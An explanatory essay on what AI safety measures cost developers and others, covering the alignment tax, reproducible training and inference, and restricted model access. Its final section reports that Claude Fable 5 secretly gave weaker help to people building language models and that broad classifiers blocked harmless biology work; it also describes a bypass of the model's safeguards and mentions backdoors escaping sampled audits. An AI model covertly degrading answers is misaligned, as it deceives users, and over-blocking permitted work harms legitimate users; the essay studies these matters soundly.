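# The Cost of Safety in AI Development and Why Developers Often Neglect It

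## What counts as a cost of safety, and who bears it?

AI safety is the work of making AI systems less likely to cause serious harm, whether through misuse, malfunction or a loss of human control. Developers, the companies and laboratories that train AI models, spend computing power, salaries and time on this work and lose some sales because of it. People outside these organizations also bear some of the costs. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a survey of the evidence by more than 100 independent experts, describes risk management in the industry as largely voluntary, with a few legal regimes beginning to require parts of it. Developers can therefore usually leave out safety measures they find too expensive.

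### Where safety enters the making of a model

To build a frontier model, one of the most capable of its time, a developer first collects and cleans an enormous body of text, images and other data. In pre-training, tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips process this data for weeks or months and adjust the model's weights, the numbers that hold what it has learned. Post-training then refines the model with selected examples and with rewards for good answers. Engineers combine the model with other software, such as a chat window and a web search tool, and release it, then monitor its performance and update it. Each time someone asks the finished model a question, chips use the weights to compute an answer, a step called inference. The data, skilled labour and compute (computing power) for a leading system cost hundreds of millions of dollars, according to the *International AI Safety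 Report 2026*.

Developers can add safety measures at each of these stages. They can remove dangerous knowledge from the training data, or use post-training to teach the model to refuse harmful requests. Before release, staff can test whether the model would help someone build a weapon. Filters around the finished system can block harmful questions and answers. Developers also choose whether to keep the weights on their own servers and let people use the model remotely, or to publish the weights for download, after which nobody can recall them. Companies often use new models internally before the public sees them, so a test timed for public release may come late for some risks.

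### The alignment tax

Researchers use the term "alignment tax", or "safety tax", for the extra cost, delay or lost capability of a safe system compared with the less safe one that the developer could have built instead. Alignment is the part of safety concerned with whether an AI system tries to do what its operators want.

The idea predates its name. In *Aligning an AGI adds significant development time*, the AI researcher and writer Eliezer Yudkowsky (2017) compared two imaginary projects to build a very advanced AI, with the same ideas and similar computers. One project hurries where it can but takes enough care to have a better than one-in-four chance of success. The other cuts every corner. Yudkowsky held that the careful project would need at least 50% more time or two more years, whichever is less. It would spend that time on extra components, longer testing, slower approval of changes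 and doing without quick solutions that a careful team cannot trust. Yudkowsky supported this with analogies to surgery, secure software and space flight, where "most of the cost of a rocket is having the rocket not explode". The analogies make a substantial delay plausible but don't establish its size for AI, and the 50% figure is a judgement.

Paul Christiano, a computer scientist who works on alignment, popularised the term "alignment tax" in a talk in August 2019 and credited Yudkowsky with the idea. Wiktionary's entry for *alignment tax* lists the talk as the first attested use and quotes his definition of it as "that cost that I incur if I insist on alignment". Christiano used the term fairly narrowly. A reader's summary under *AI alignment landscape*, his post about the talk, notes that the tax covers only alignment, not making AI competent or coping with its effects on society. Later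 writers broadened the term. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) defines a safety tax as any cost, financial or otherwise, that may be needed to make a system safe. The wider sense fits a developer's decisions better, since alignment research and protecting weights from theft compete for the same staff and chips.

LessWrong's *Alignment tax*, an entry on a discussion site for AI safety, describes two extremes for the size of the tax. With no tax, a safe system performs as well as an unsafe one, so nobody has a reason to build the unsafe one. With the maximum tax, making the system safe destroys all of its value. The actual tax presumably falls between these extremes. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* gives an example of a tax near the maximum. The world could avoid catastrophe by building only AI at the 2010 level, but people would have to give up so much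 that many would build more advanced systems anyway. Developers also have to estimate the tax in advance. *Pop culture alignment research and taxes*, a 2022 blog post, argues that its true size becomes clear only in retrospect, while the fear of losing to a faster rival is vivid from the start.

EA Forum's *Alignment tax* summarises two responses to the tax that Christiano identified. One is to make developers more willing to bear it, by persuading them individually or by helping groups of them coordinate so that all bear it together. The other is to reduce the tax through research, either by improving kinds of AI that are easier to align or by finding ways to align the kinds developers already use.

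### Six kinds of cost

AI Impacts' *Three kinds of competitiveness* sorts proposals for safe AI by how well they compete on performance, cost and date of arrival. In *Distinguishing three alignment taxes*, Jan Leike, then an alignment researcher at OpenAI, similarly divided the tax into worse performance, development expense and time to deployment. Dividing it further, into six parts, makes it easier to see who bears each part.

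- Compute: chip-hours for safety training, testing and research, plus the extra inference when a second model checks the first one's answers.
- Money and staff: pay for researchers, security engineers and the people who rate a model's answers, and fees for outside testers.
- Delay: the time between the day a developer could have released a model, or begun to train the next one, and the day it does.
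- Lost capability: tasks that the safer model does worse or refuses, including legitimate ones.
- Lost revenue: sales that the developer forgoes because its product comes late, costs more or refuses too much.
- Lost openness: weights, methods and test results that the developer withholds for safety's sake and that other people would have used.

The six kinds of cost overlap, so adding them up counts some costs twice. Delay causes lost revenue, for example, and compute costs money. Some kinds can also be converted into others. Leike suggested measuring lost capability by the extra inference compute a safer model needs to match its old performance. If, to do so, the model must always write two answers and keep the better one, it uses twice the compute, which is a tax of 100%.

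Machine-learning papers often count only lost capability as a cost of safety. *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning* (2026) defines the alignment tax as how far a model's score on a set of general tests falls after safety training. This measure is easy to compute but incomplete, because a method can have a low tax while adding hardly any safety. *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (2026) addresses this by first fixing a safety target, such as a maximum rate of harmful answers. It then separately records the data or compute needed to reach the target and the capability lost in the process. Two methods are comparable only if both reach the same target.

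The capability tax can even be negative. OpenAI used human ratings to train its InstructGPT models to follow instructions, and according to Leike, people on average preferred the answers of a version with 1.3 billion weights to those of the original 175-billion-weight GPT-3. A developer would pay for that training even if it cared nothing about safety, so counting the whole expense as a cost of safety would overstate that cost. Similarly, companies withhold weights and methods to protect trade secrets as well as to prevent misuse, so withholding them counts as a cost of safety only if the companies would otherwise have shared them.

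### How often the bill comes, and to whom

Writing a new safety test is a one-off cost, while running it on each new model is a recurring one. The one-off work usually reduces the recurring cost. Leike recalled that OpenAI's alignment training took about nine months for GPT-3 and later about three, because the team could reuse its data and code. He cautioned that more capable models will at some point need different techniques, and the developer will then have to repeat the setup work.

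In *Safety tax functions*, Owen Cotton-Barratt (2024) linked the cost of safety to the nature of the problem. Some dangers have a lasting solution. Once builders know about fire-resistant materials, they can keep using them in ever larger buildings. Computer security requires continued spending because each advance in the underlying technology gives attackers new openings. Cotton-Barratt expressed the safety tax as the ratio of spending on safety to spending on capability, and expected the necessary ratio to peak while the safety research is still unfinished and then settle at a lower level. The peak probably matters most for whether developers will pay. A tax that never exceeds 0.1% should cause little trouble, while one of a thousand times the capability budget would take very serious coordination.

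A recurring safety cost need not apply to every task a model does. The post *Can the Safety Tax Be Highly Concentrated?* proposes reserving expensive, specialised AI agents for the fewer than 1% of tasks that carry catastrophic risk. If such an agent cost ten times as much to run as an ordinary one and handled 1% of the work, running costs would rise by only 9%. The saving depends on someone recognising the dangerous tasks in advance.

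The developer pays for compute and staff, and loses revenue. Users wait longer, pay more, or have reasonable requests refused. Much of the harm from reduced openness falls on outside researchers. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns that low transparency makes it harder for them to study advanced systems, so secrecy that protects against misuse can also hide flaws.

Costs to outsiders are what economists call externalities, which are costs or benefits that fall on people outside a decision and that the decision-maker therefore ignores. The harm that safety measures prevent is often external too. Suppose a safeguard costs a developer $2 million and prevents $10 million of expected damage, of which only $1 million would ever reach the developer through lawsuits and departing customers. The safeguard has an expected net benefit of $8 million for society, but it leaves the developer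 $1 million worse off. *Taxing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) argues that AI firms are generally in this position, because they make large private gains and do not bear the full social costs. The benefits of safety research can also be external. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) points out that this research has high upfront costs and that its results spill over to others. Rivals benefit from a company's discoveries without paying for them, so companies probably do too little safety research.

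A technology race, in which arriving first brings a large advantage, adds a different pressure. A company that releases a product a month late in an ordinary market loses a month of sales and perhaps some customers, but in a race it may lose a lead that it can never recover. A state may fear that a rival will gain lasting military superiority. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study of 272 experts' opinions, describes developers and states rushing to build and deploy AI for strategic or economic advantage, which makes them more likely to release unsafe systems. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) contrasts such a race with ordinary research and development, where a safety test usually causes nothing worse than a delay. Even a developer that cares about outsiders can feel pressure to race if it expects a less careful rival to win, and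 game theorists have built formal models of that pressure.

### The tradeoff between safety and usefulness

*Efficient tradeoffs and the safety-usefulness tradeoff model* gives a simple model of how a developer might decide which safety costs to accept. It comes from Redwood Research, a group that studies how to limit the damage that misaligned AI could do. In this model, the developer wants its AI to be useful and will sacrifice only so much usefulness for safety. Within that limit, its safety budget, it chooses the measures that remove the most risk for each unit of usefulness lost.

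Someone who wants more safety can then either improve safety techniques or persuade the developer to accept a larger sacrifice. Suppose the developer will accept a 5% slowdown, and monitoring its AI uses up all of it. If researchers find a way to monitor just as well with a 2% slowdown, the developer can use the remaining 3% for another safety measure. If employees instead persuade the managers to accept a 10% slowdown, the developer can add measures that already exist. These approaches are similar to Christiano's two responses, lowering the tax and raising the will to pay it.

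Redwood Research describes two kinds of developer. One shares safety advocates' worries but feels rushed, for instance because a competitor is a year behind and it thinks letting that competitor catch up would be disastrous. The other is less worried, but will make concessions, up to some total cost, to valued employees who might otherwise quit. Those employees can choose the measures that do the most good within that limit.

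The post also warns that this picture fails when the pressure comes from people with other beliefs or priorities, because the developer then tries to satisfy them rather than reduce risk. If uninformed employees complain, the company adopts whatever calms them at the lowest cost. Outside assessors concentrate on what they can justify to their own audience. Legislators have to name measures in advance and prefer ones that inspectors can verify, and companies lobby over the wording. An effective, low-cost safeguard can lose to a worse one that is easier to explain. Redwood Research considers these cases plausibly more important than the simple ones, which limits how much low cost alone can help a technique get adopted. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) states that developers are more likely to adopt methods that are easy to add and reduce capability only slightly. That is reasonable where developers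 weigh cost against risk, but less certain where they are answering to a regulator or the press.

### An invented example: two months of testing

Imagine a developer that has finished a model and could release it today. Instead, it spends 60 days testing whether the model would help someone carry out a cyberattack. The figures that follow are made up.

The tests delay release by two months and keep 2,000 chips busy day and night, which comes to 2.88 million chip-hours, or about $5.8 million at $2 an hour. Thirty staff at $40,000 each a month add $2.4 million. If the model would have earned $2 million a day and its successor will replace it on a fixed date, the developer permanently loses $120 million in revenue. If the successor is also delayed by two months, much of that revenue is postponed rather than lost, but every later model may be delayed too.

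Testing by itself does not reduce a model's capabilities. But if tests show that the model is good at hacking and the developer trains it to refuse hacking requests, it will also refuse some security professionals with legitimate purposes. Testing could either increase or reduce openness, since the developer might publish most of its results, which outsiders would not otherwise have had, but withhold details that would serve as instructions for an attack.

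Writing the tests is mostly a one-off expense, but running them takes staff time and chip-hours for each new model. Customers and outside researchers wait two months without compensation. The people an attack would have harmed benefit most and pay nothing. If a rival releases a similar model during the delay, some customers may leave for good, so the developer could keep losing revenue after the tests end. On these figures, the lost revenue is almost fifteen times the direct expense, so cheaper chips would hardly change the developer's decision. Starting some of the tests during training might, because it would shorten the delay.

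## Why is reproducible AI development expensive?

Reproducibility is the ability to repeat a training run, a test or a model's behaviour and get the same result. It helps with safety because engineers can replay a model's dangerous behaviour exactly and look for the step that went wrong. An outside auditor can also rerun a developer's computation to check that the developer did what it claimed. When a developer changes a model to fix a fault, it can compare the model's behaviour before and after, and be confident that any difference comes from the fix.

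Ordinary software makes it harder to compare a model before and after a safety fix, because the software itself can change the model's answers. In *Detent*, Xin, Feng and colleagues (2026) gave a model the same 1,319 school mathematics problems while changing only how busy the server was, and 33 of the answers changed. A developer that saw 33 answers change after a safety fix could not tell from that alone whether the fix had done anything.

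The cost of reproducibility depends on what someone wants to repeat. The cheapest goal is to repeat a published finding, which means another team reruns the experiment and reaches the same conclusion, even if individual answers differ. A stricter goal is to repeat a model's output exactly, so that the same prompt always produces the same text. The most demanding goal is to repeat a whole training run and get identical weights.

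How hard it is to repeat a computation exactly also depends on the hardware. *OPEN-1B* (Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes determinism, where a computation gives the same result every time on the same machine, from a stricter kind of reproducibility, where it gives the same result on different kinds of chip. An auditor who doesn't have the same hardware as the developer needs the stricter kind.

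### Why identical inputs give different outputs

Computers store most of the numbers in an AI model in floating-point form, which keeps a limited number of significant digits and rounds off the rest. The order of additions can therefore change the result. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, which the AI company published in September 2025, gives an extreme example:

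(0.1 + 10^20) − 10^20 = 0

0.1 + (10^20 − 10^20) = 0.1

In the first line, 0.1 is so small compared with 10^20 that rounding removes it before the subtraction. In the second, the two large numbers cancel first, so 0.1 remains. A language model adds long lists of numbers at every step, and the order of those additions is not fixed.

The main reason is batching. To use their chips efficiently, companies process many users' requests together, and the size of the batch changes with traffic. *CoRun* (Zhao, Yang et al., 2026) gives the example of a request that requires adding four numbers. If the request is alone, the chip splits the sum between two processors to keep both busy, and computes (a + b) + (c + d). If three other requests arrive with it, each processor takes whole requests and adds the numbers from left to right, as ((a + b) + c) + d. The two sums are mathematically equal but can differ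 in the last digit when a chip computes them.

Such a small difference usually has no visible effect. But a language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and each token influences the ones after it. When two candidates are almost equally likely, a rounding difference can change which one the model picks, and the texts then diverge. Thinking Machines Lab sent the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times to Qwen3-235B, a large open-weight model. It set the temperature, which controls randomness, to zero, so that the model always chose the most likely token. It still got 80 different answers. All 1,000 responses matched for the first 102 tokens, after which 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City".

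Thinking Machines Lab showed that when a model answers questions, the same batch of requests gives the same result every time. Users see variation because they can't control which other users' requests are in the batch. The cause is rarely parallel processors finishing in an unpredictable order, as many engineers had thought.

Unpredictable finishing order does matter in training, because many processors contribute to each gradient, the value the training software uses to adjust a weight. *FoldAttention* (2026) explains that the exact result depends on the order in which these contributions arrive. Switching to another type of chip causes further differences, since chips with different numbers of processors divide the same sum differently. A large model also runs on many chips at once, which must combine their partial sums in some order.

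Random sampling is a more familiar cause. Chatbots usually run at a temperature above zero, so they pick each token partly by chance. Engineers can fix the seed, the number that starts the random number generator, but this may not be enough. Donaghy and colleagues point out that an ordinary processor, an Nvidia chip and an Apple chip each produce a different random sequence from the same seed.

AI agents add another source of variation because they use outside tools. A web search may return different pages tomorrow, and a database may have new entries. Even a deterministic model will then act differently, so developers must save everything the tools returned to replay a run exactly.

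### The cost of repeating an output

To remove the effect of batching, engineers can write the model's basic calculations so that they always add numbers in the same order. This slows the chip down because the most efficient order depends on the batch size. An order that suits a full batch leaves processors idle when the batch is small, while choosing one for small batches creates extra work on full ones. Thinking Machines Lab timed its version of this method on the small model Qwen3-8B, using one chip to produce 1,000 answers of about 100 tokens each. The normal software took 26 seconds. The deterministic version took 55 seconds at first and 42 after the team improved one component, which was still 62% longer than the normal software, though the team had made little effort to optimise it.

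Two widely used programs for running models, SGLang and vLLM, later added deterministic modes. Researchers, including Gond, Kamath and colleagues (2026) in *LLM-42*, have measured the overhead these modes add and proposed alternatives that add less.

| Source | Model and hardware | Workload | Built-in deterministic mode | Proposed alternative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gond and colleagues | Llama-3.1-8B, H100 chips | Chats, long documents and synthetic requests | SGLang: 24–36% less throughput | 2% less when one request in 11 needs exact output |
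| Zhao and colleagues | Qwen3-235B, DeepSeek-V3, Hy3 | Production traffic, code editing and synthetic requests | vLLM: up to 74% less throughput | 15–324% more throughput than vLLM's mode |
| Xin and colleagues | Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen3-30B, four H100 chips | Chats and long documents | Both programs: 1.67–10.3 times the normal time per token | 1.04–1.17 times the normal time per token |

Each of these alternatives has a weakness. Gond and colleagues let the model write with the fast, ordinary calculations, then recheck the text in blocks of fixed size and redo any part that differs. Only requests that must have exact output need the extra computation. In SGLang's own mode, by contrast, one such request slowed every request in its batch. With 11 requests running, throughput fell from 931 tokens a second to 415. Zhao and colleagues fill every batch up to the same size with dummy entries, which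 works well on a busy server but wastes most of the chip's capacity with only one user. Xin and colleagues keep the fast calculations and fix only the few settings that depend on the batch. They have to tune those settings to the expected traffic, and tuning them for the wrong kind can make the model take about four times as long.

Some developers report even smaller slowdowns. *EigenAI* (2026) found that response times rose by about 1.8% on Nvidia's Hopper chips. According to *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the Chinese developer DeepSeek built deterministic calculations into its training and inference software "with minimal performance overhead". The tests used different models and workloads, so they don't form a single trend, but much of the early slowdown evidently came from unoptimised software.

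Keeping outputs exactly reproducible also adds maintenance costs. *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (2026) found identical results on repeated runs only when the chip model, software versions, number format and division of work among chips all stayed the same. To replay an incident two years later, a developer would need to keep the old software working and have the right chips available. *Hawkeye* (2026) describes a way to imitate a graphics chip's arithmetic on an ordinary processor, so that an auditor can rerun a calculation without owning the original chip.

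Developers can save money by limiting exactly reproducible output to the tasks that need it. Gond and colleagues list evaluations, safety audits and software tests as such tasks, and note that creative tasks benefit from variety. *A Paired Testing Protocol for Batch-Conditioned Refusal Robustness in LLM Serving* (2026), which examines whether batch size affects a model's refusals, reran just 55 candidate cases in deterministic mode, so even a tenfold slowdown would cost very little.

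### The cost of repeating a training run

*Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism* (Srivastava, Arora and Boneh, 2024) considers a client who pays a company to train a model and suspects the company of cheating. The company might, for example, have planted a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that a particular input triggers. An auditor can repeat the training and compare the weights, but the comparison can reveal cheating only if honest training gives the same weights on the company's chips and the auditor's.

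One solution is for the company and the auditor to calculate with more digits than the final model needs and round after each operation, which removes most of the tiny differences between their results. When a value lies close to the boundary between rounding up and rounding down, the company records which way it rounded and the auditor copies that choice. With this method, results matched exactly across three types of Nvidia chip for ResNet-50, an image model with 23 million weights, and GPT-2, a language model with 117 million. Training took the company 1.2 to 1.4 times as long as it would without the method, and the auditor 1.3 to 1.7 times as long. A cryptographic proof of correct training needs no trusted auditor but was far slower. One step of a small image model took 22 minutes, compared with six seconds using the rounding method.

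*Verde* (2025) instead fixed the order of the operations themselves, using a software library called RepOps. It reported less than 30% extra time for large matrix multiplications, the main operation in AI training. The slowdown was much greater in a complete training run. Donaghy and colleagues, at the company Gensyn, used RepOps to train Open-1B, a language model with 1.6 billion weights, on 400 billion tokens of text. On their six servers with eight H100 chips each, ordinary optimised software processed 1.14 million tokens a second, while the reproducible version processed about 217,000, roughly a fifth as many.

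The team also calculated a hash, a short digital fingerprint, of the model's full state at every step, which cut the speed further to 169,000 tokens a second. Training took 27.8 days, while ordinary software would have taken about four at the measured speeds. Partly because of this overhead, the team trained Open-1B on about a tenth as much text as a comparable model, OLMo 2 1B, and it scored lower on benchmarks. In return, anyone can replay any step of its training on a home computer and check that the result matches exactly.

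Much of this overhead comes from supporting many kinds of hardware. To get the same result everywhere, RepOps has to copy the behaviour of the least capable chip, even on machines that could do better. The overhead is smaller for a developer that only wants to repeat runs on its own chips. *DASH* (2026) reports that determinism reduces throughput by up to 37.9% in the backward pass of FlashAttention-3, a widely used attention program, and offers a schedule that makes this pass up to 1.28 times faster. *FoldAttention* reports a maximum reduction of 25% for the newer FlashAttention-4. Training includes many other operations, so a whole run should slow down by less than these figures.

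### Storage, staff and privacy

To replay part of a training run, an auditor needs a checkpoint, a saved copy of the model from which training can resume. For a hypothetical model with a trillion weights, a checkpoint might store 12 bytes per weight, four for the weight itself and eight for two running averages that the training software keeps. One checkpoint would then take up 12 terabytes, and a thousand would take up 12 petabytes. At an assumed $20 per terabyte per month, storing all thousand would cost the developer $240,000 a month, or about $2.9 million a year. If deterministic training also added 25% to a $200 million compute bill, the slowdown would cost $50 million, far more than the storage.

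Hashes reduce the work of an audit. In Srivastava and colleagues' scheme, the two sides compare hashes of their checkpoints, repeatedly halving the range that contains their first disagreement. With a thousand checkpoints, about ten comparisons locate the disputed stretch of training, and a judge needs to replay only that stretch. Saving fewer checkpoints would reduce storage costs but lengthen the replay.

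Replaying a conversation also requires records of the prompts, the random seed, the software versions and the tools' replies. Many conversations contain private information that a developer would otherwise delete, and a longer archive does more damage if it leaks. Developers may also be unable to share training data because it contains personal information or copyrighted material. An auditor may need a copy of the weights too, which creates another place they could be stolen from.

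Staff costs are harder to measure. Gond and colleagues warn that a deterministic mode requires engineers to maintain a second set of basic calculations and adapt it to new models and chips. Xin and colleagues estimate that testing all 18,472 settings of one attention program once would occupy four chips for nearly five days. Slower software also delays research. If each experiment takes 25% longer, a team with a fixed number of chips can run 20% fewer experiments.

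Some of this spending pays for itself. DeepSeek uses deterministic training to find hardware and software faults. Exact calculations can also stabilise reinforcement learning, the part of post-training that uses rewards. The software that generates the answers and the software that learns from them often calculate slightly different probabilities, and the mismatch can ruin a run. When Xin and colleagues made the probabilities match exactly, training remained stable, while the ordinary version collapsed. Thinking Machines Lab had a similar result, although a standard statistical correction also prevented the collapse. As with InstructGPT's training, the cost of safety includes only what a developer wouldn't pay for anyway, such as letting outsiders check its work.

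### Seven requirements for reproducible AI

Free-software projects such as Debian have spent more than a decade on "reproducible builds". Anyone can convert a program's published source code into a working program and check that it matches the official version bit for bit, which would expose tampering along the way. Hatta (2026), in *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft*, proposes a similar standard for artificial general intelligence (AGI), here meaning AI that can improve or copy itself. It has seven requirements:

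1. The developer lists every input, including the exact training data, code, settings and starting weights.
2. The same inputs produce the same weights. Where scale makes this infeasible, the developer states a "reproducibility budget": how much numerical difference it allows, and which statistical test decides.
3. The developer discloses the software and hardware it used, or supplies software that gives the same results on other machines.
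4. Independent organisations retrain the model, or at least rerun it, and publish hashes of the results.
5. A system that modifies itself keeps a signed, permanent log of every change, including new code, data and checkpoints.
6. Each modified version remains reproducible. Hatta calls this a research target, since no existing design demonstrably achieves it.
7. The whole scheme is affordable.

The seventh requirement limits all the others because Hatta expects people to ignore any rule they cannot afford, and thinks that few could make a trillion-weight model fully reproducible in 2026. The proposal therefore starts with small, specialised models, uses the cheaper deterministic methods, and lets auditors rebuild samples of a training run instead of all of it. Hatta also acknowledges that strict rules could favour large companies, which can most easily pay for compliance, and suggests scaling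 the requirements to model size and sharing the checking facilities.

Open-1B's fivefold slowdown supports Hatta's caution. But the full standard would apply last to the most capable models, where a hidden flaw could do the most harm.

### How exact does the evidence need to be?

In *Reproducibility*, Mason-Williams and Mason-Williams (2025) argue that weak research standards in AI already harm policy. Officials can't easily tell solid findings from poor ones, which gives companies with inside knowledge an advantage. The number of computer science papers published each year rose by 72% between 2019 and 2024, compared with 26% in biomedicine, so the problem may be growing.

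Research in other fields shows that unreliable findings can mislead governments and doctors. A 2010 economics paper linked high government debt to slow growth, and supporters of spending cuts in Europe cited it. Other researchers later tried to repeat the analysis and found missing data and calculation errors. In cancer biology, a project tried to repeat 193 experiments but could complete only 50, in which the effects were on average 85% smaller than in the original papers. In psychology, 36% of 100 repeated studies gave a significant result in the same direction as the original. These cases are not direct evidence that unreliable research has distorted AI policy.

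Mason-Williams and Mason-Williams recommend that researchers register their predictions before an experiment, use larger samples and publish negative results. These measures help others repeat a finding without requiring identical outputs. They are also fairly cheap in AI, where researchers can often enlarge a sample by running more prompts instead of recruiting volunteers.

For many safety decisions, this statistical kind of repeatability is enough. If a model gives dangerous answers to 2% of 10,000 randomly chosen test prompts, the margin of error is about 0.3 percentage points. A regulator deciding whether 2% is acceptable does not need the model to repeat each answer exactly.

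Some methods for checking training also require less computation. Liu and Sharma (2026), in *Training Witnesses*, combine quick measurements of a model's behaviour during training with occasional replays, and report minimal overhead for models with 100 million to 2 billion weights. *OVIG* (2026) compares gradients and accepts small differences that normal hardware variation could cause.

Donaghy and colleagues object that approximate checks could miss a backdoor, because a developer can plant one with only a few pieces of training data. This matters more when the auditor has less trust in the developer. Suppose an auditor divides a training run into 1,000 segments and replays 100 at random. If the developer tampered with 50 segments, the auditor has a better than 99% chance of replaying at least one of them. If the developer tampered with only one, the chance is 10%, and raising it to 90%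 would mean replaying 900 segments, which takes nearly as much compute as repeating the whole run. Liu and Sharma's method partly addresses this by also letting an auditor ask whether the developer used a particular piece of data, but the auditor has to know which data to ask about.

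## What does it cost to restrict access to a model?

Sharing data, code and weights with auditors makes a model easier to misuse or steal, so developers also spend money on restricting access. They do this in four main ways, often using several at once.

| Form of restriction | Harm it prevents | Main costs | Who pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staged release: the developer publishes weaker versions first and the strongest last | Misuse before anyone has studied the model or prepared defences | Delay | Researchers and users who wait; the developer, if it sells the model |
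| Server-only access: users send requests but never hold the weights | Removal of safeguards, and misuse that nobody can see or stop | Servers and monitoring; lost openness | The developer; researchers who need the weights |
| Vetted access: only approved people or organisations may use the model | Use by criminals and hostile states | Lost sales; checks on applicants | The developer; everyone who does not qualify |
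| Internal security: the developer guards its weights and methods | Theft by outsiders or staff | Guards, special hardware and buildings, slower research | Mostly the developer |

### GPT-2 and GPT-3

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model that wrote unusually fluent text. OpenAI feared that people would use the model to mass-produce fake news and spam, so it first published only a small version and then released larger ones in stages, the last in November. *The Artefacts of Intelligence*, Shevlane's Oxford doctoral thesis, examines this staged release and the later launch of GPT-3, drawing on 42 interviews with members of the AI research community.

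OpenAI was not selling GPT-2, so the delay cost it little revenue. The delay mainly burdened other researchers. Researchers normally publish the software behind a paper promptly, which lets colleagues check that a model performs as described and build on it. With GPT-2, they had to wait for the full model or train their own. Shevlane reports that researchers and the field's institutions resisted attempts to change these sharing habits.

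Staged release also works only if others hold back too. While OpenAI was withholding the largest version of GPT-2, another group trained a similar model to write fake news, an undergraduate set out to reproduce GPT-2, and other researchers eventually replicated it with the help of free computing power. The largest version had only 1.5 billion weights, so a small team could build a copy, and OpenAI could delay misuse by a few months at most.

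GPT-3, which followed in 2020, was more than 100 times as large. OpenAI kept the weights on its own servers and offered access through an API, a connection that lets other people's software send requests to the model. Shevlane calls the expense of training such a large model a "compute moat" because it kept most would-be copiers out. Unlike a developer that publishes the weights, OpenAI could approve or reject each use, for example by allowing a translation tool but not a spam generator, and could change its rules as it learned how people misused the model.

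This restriction cost money but also brought in revenue, because customers paid for GPT-3. Academics fared worse. Shevlane distinguishes the scope of their access (how many of them could use the model) from its depth (how much they could do with it). Someone who can only send prompts cannot look inside a model to find out why it gives a harmful answer. Shevlane's thesis also describes a missed opportunity to study how people were using GPT-3.

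### Claude Mythos Preview and Project Glasswing

In April 2026 the AI developer Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model exceptionally good at finding and exploiting software flaws, and declined to sell it to the public. Anthropic's *Claude Project Glasswing* describes a programme that instead gave access to organisations whose software many people depend on, so that they could repair flaws before attackers had similar tools. The launch partners included Apple, Google, Microsoft and JPMorganChase, and more than 40 other organisations received access.

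Participants paid $25 per million tokens they sent to the model and $125 per million it generated. Anthropic committed up to $100 million in usage credits and $4 million in donations to open-source security groups. The credits cost Anthropic only the compute used to serve them, which is presumably less than their face value. Anthropic also gave up sales to every customer outside the programme, but did not estimate that loss in its announcements.

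By June the first 50 or so partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws, according to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026). The company then admitted about 150 more organisations from over 15 countries, each of which first had to meet its security requirements. That made roughly 200 in all, but Anthropic expected hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and software maintainers to need such tools eventually. Without access, the rest could not defend their software as well. People were already finding flaws faster than they could verify and repair them, though, so wider access would not have sped up every fix.

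Every approved user gives unauthorised people another possible way to reach the model. *Closing the AI Security Gap* describes a reported breach in which an unauthorised group reached Mythos Preview through a contractor's access on the day Project Glasswing began. Developers therefore have to check partners' account security as well as their identity.

### Claude Fable 5 and its wrongly blocked requests

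On June 9, 2026, Anthropic released the same class of model to everyone under the name Claude Fable 5, just over a week after filing confidentially for a stock market listing (Fortune, 2026). The timing doesn't prove that investors influenced the decision, but a company preparing to sell shares has an obvious reason to want its best product on the market.

Claude Mythos 5 uses the same underlying model as Fable 5 but with some safeguards removed, and only vetted partners could use it. In Fable 5, separate AI systems called classifiers screen for requests about hacking, biology and chemistry, and for attempts to copy the model's abilities. When they flag a request, an older and weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers instead and the user sees a notice. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 both cost $10 per million input tokens and $50 per million output tokens, 60% less than Mythos Preview.

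Anthropic reported at launch that the classifiers triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions, and acknowledged that some of the requests they caught were harmless. The rate varied widely between users. According to Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), the company deliberately blocked almost all biology questions at launch. If biologists account for 2% of sessions, the classifiers can trigger in nearly all of those sessions and the overall rate can still be below 5%.

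Anthropic chose such a broad filter because building a precise one first would have delayed the release by weeks or months. In August it introduced a narrower version that cut biology-related diversions by about 85%. This version let people ask about symptoms or laboratory results but still diverted questions about virology, toxicology and molecular design, so professional biologists could not use the model for much of their work. Most of the burden of the safeguard fell on them, while programmers and office workers got the new model weeks or months earlier than they otherwise might have.

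Silicon Canals found in Anthropic's technical documentation that Fable 5, at launch, gave worse help to people it detected building advanced language models, without telling them. Users who see that they are blocked lose some time but can take the question elsewhere, while users who get a deliberately weakened answer may rely on it or waste days looking for their own mistake.

Anthropic bore other costs itself. In the month before launch, it moved staff from other teams to double the number of researchers and engineers working on the safeguards. It also began keeping business customers' data for 30 days to help detect attacks. Anthropic wrote in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that this change "carries real costs for us with customers". According to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*, by November the company was preparing an alternative in which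 automated monitoring would run on data that stayed in the customer's own systems.

Three days after the release, the US government barred foreign nationals from using both models. Researchers at Amazon had found a way to make Fable 5 identify software flaws despite its safeguards. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it cut off every customer. General access resumed on July 1. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that all eight other models Anthropic tested, including some much weaker ones, could produce the one working exploit that caused concern. If so, the suspension prevented very little harm. Anthropic had an interest in that conclusion, although government researchers who tested the safeguards agreed that they were very strong.

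To end the suspension, Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocked the reported technique more than 99% of the time. The classifier also flagged more harmless requests during ordinary programming, so part of the burden fell on users who had nothing to do with the dispute.

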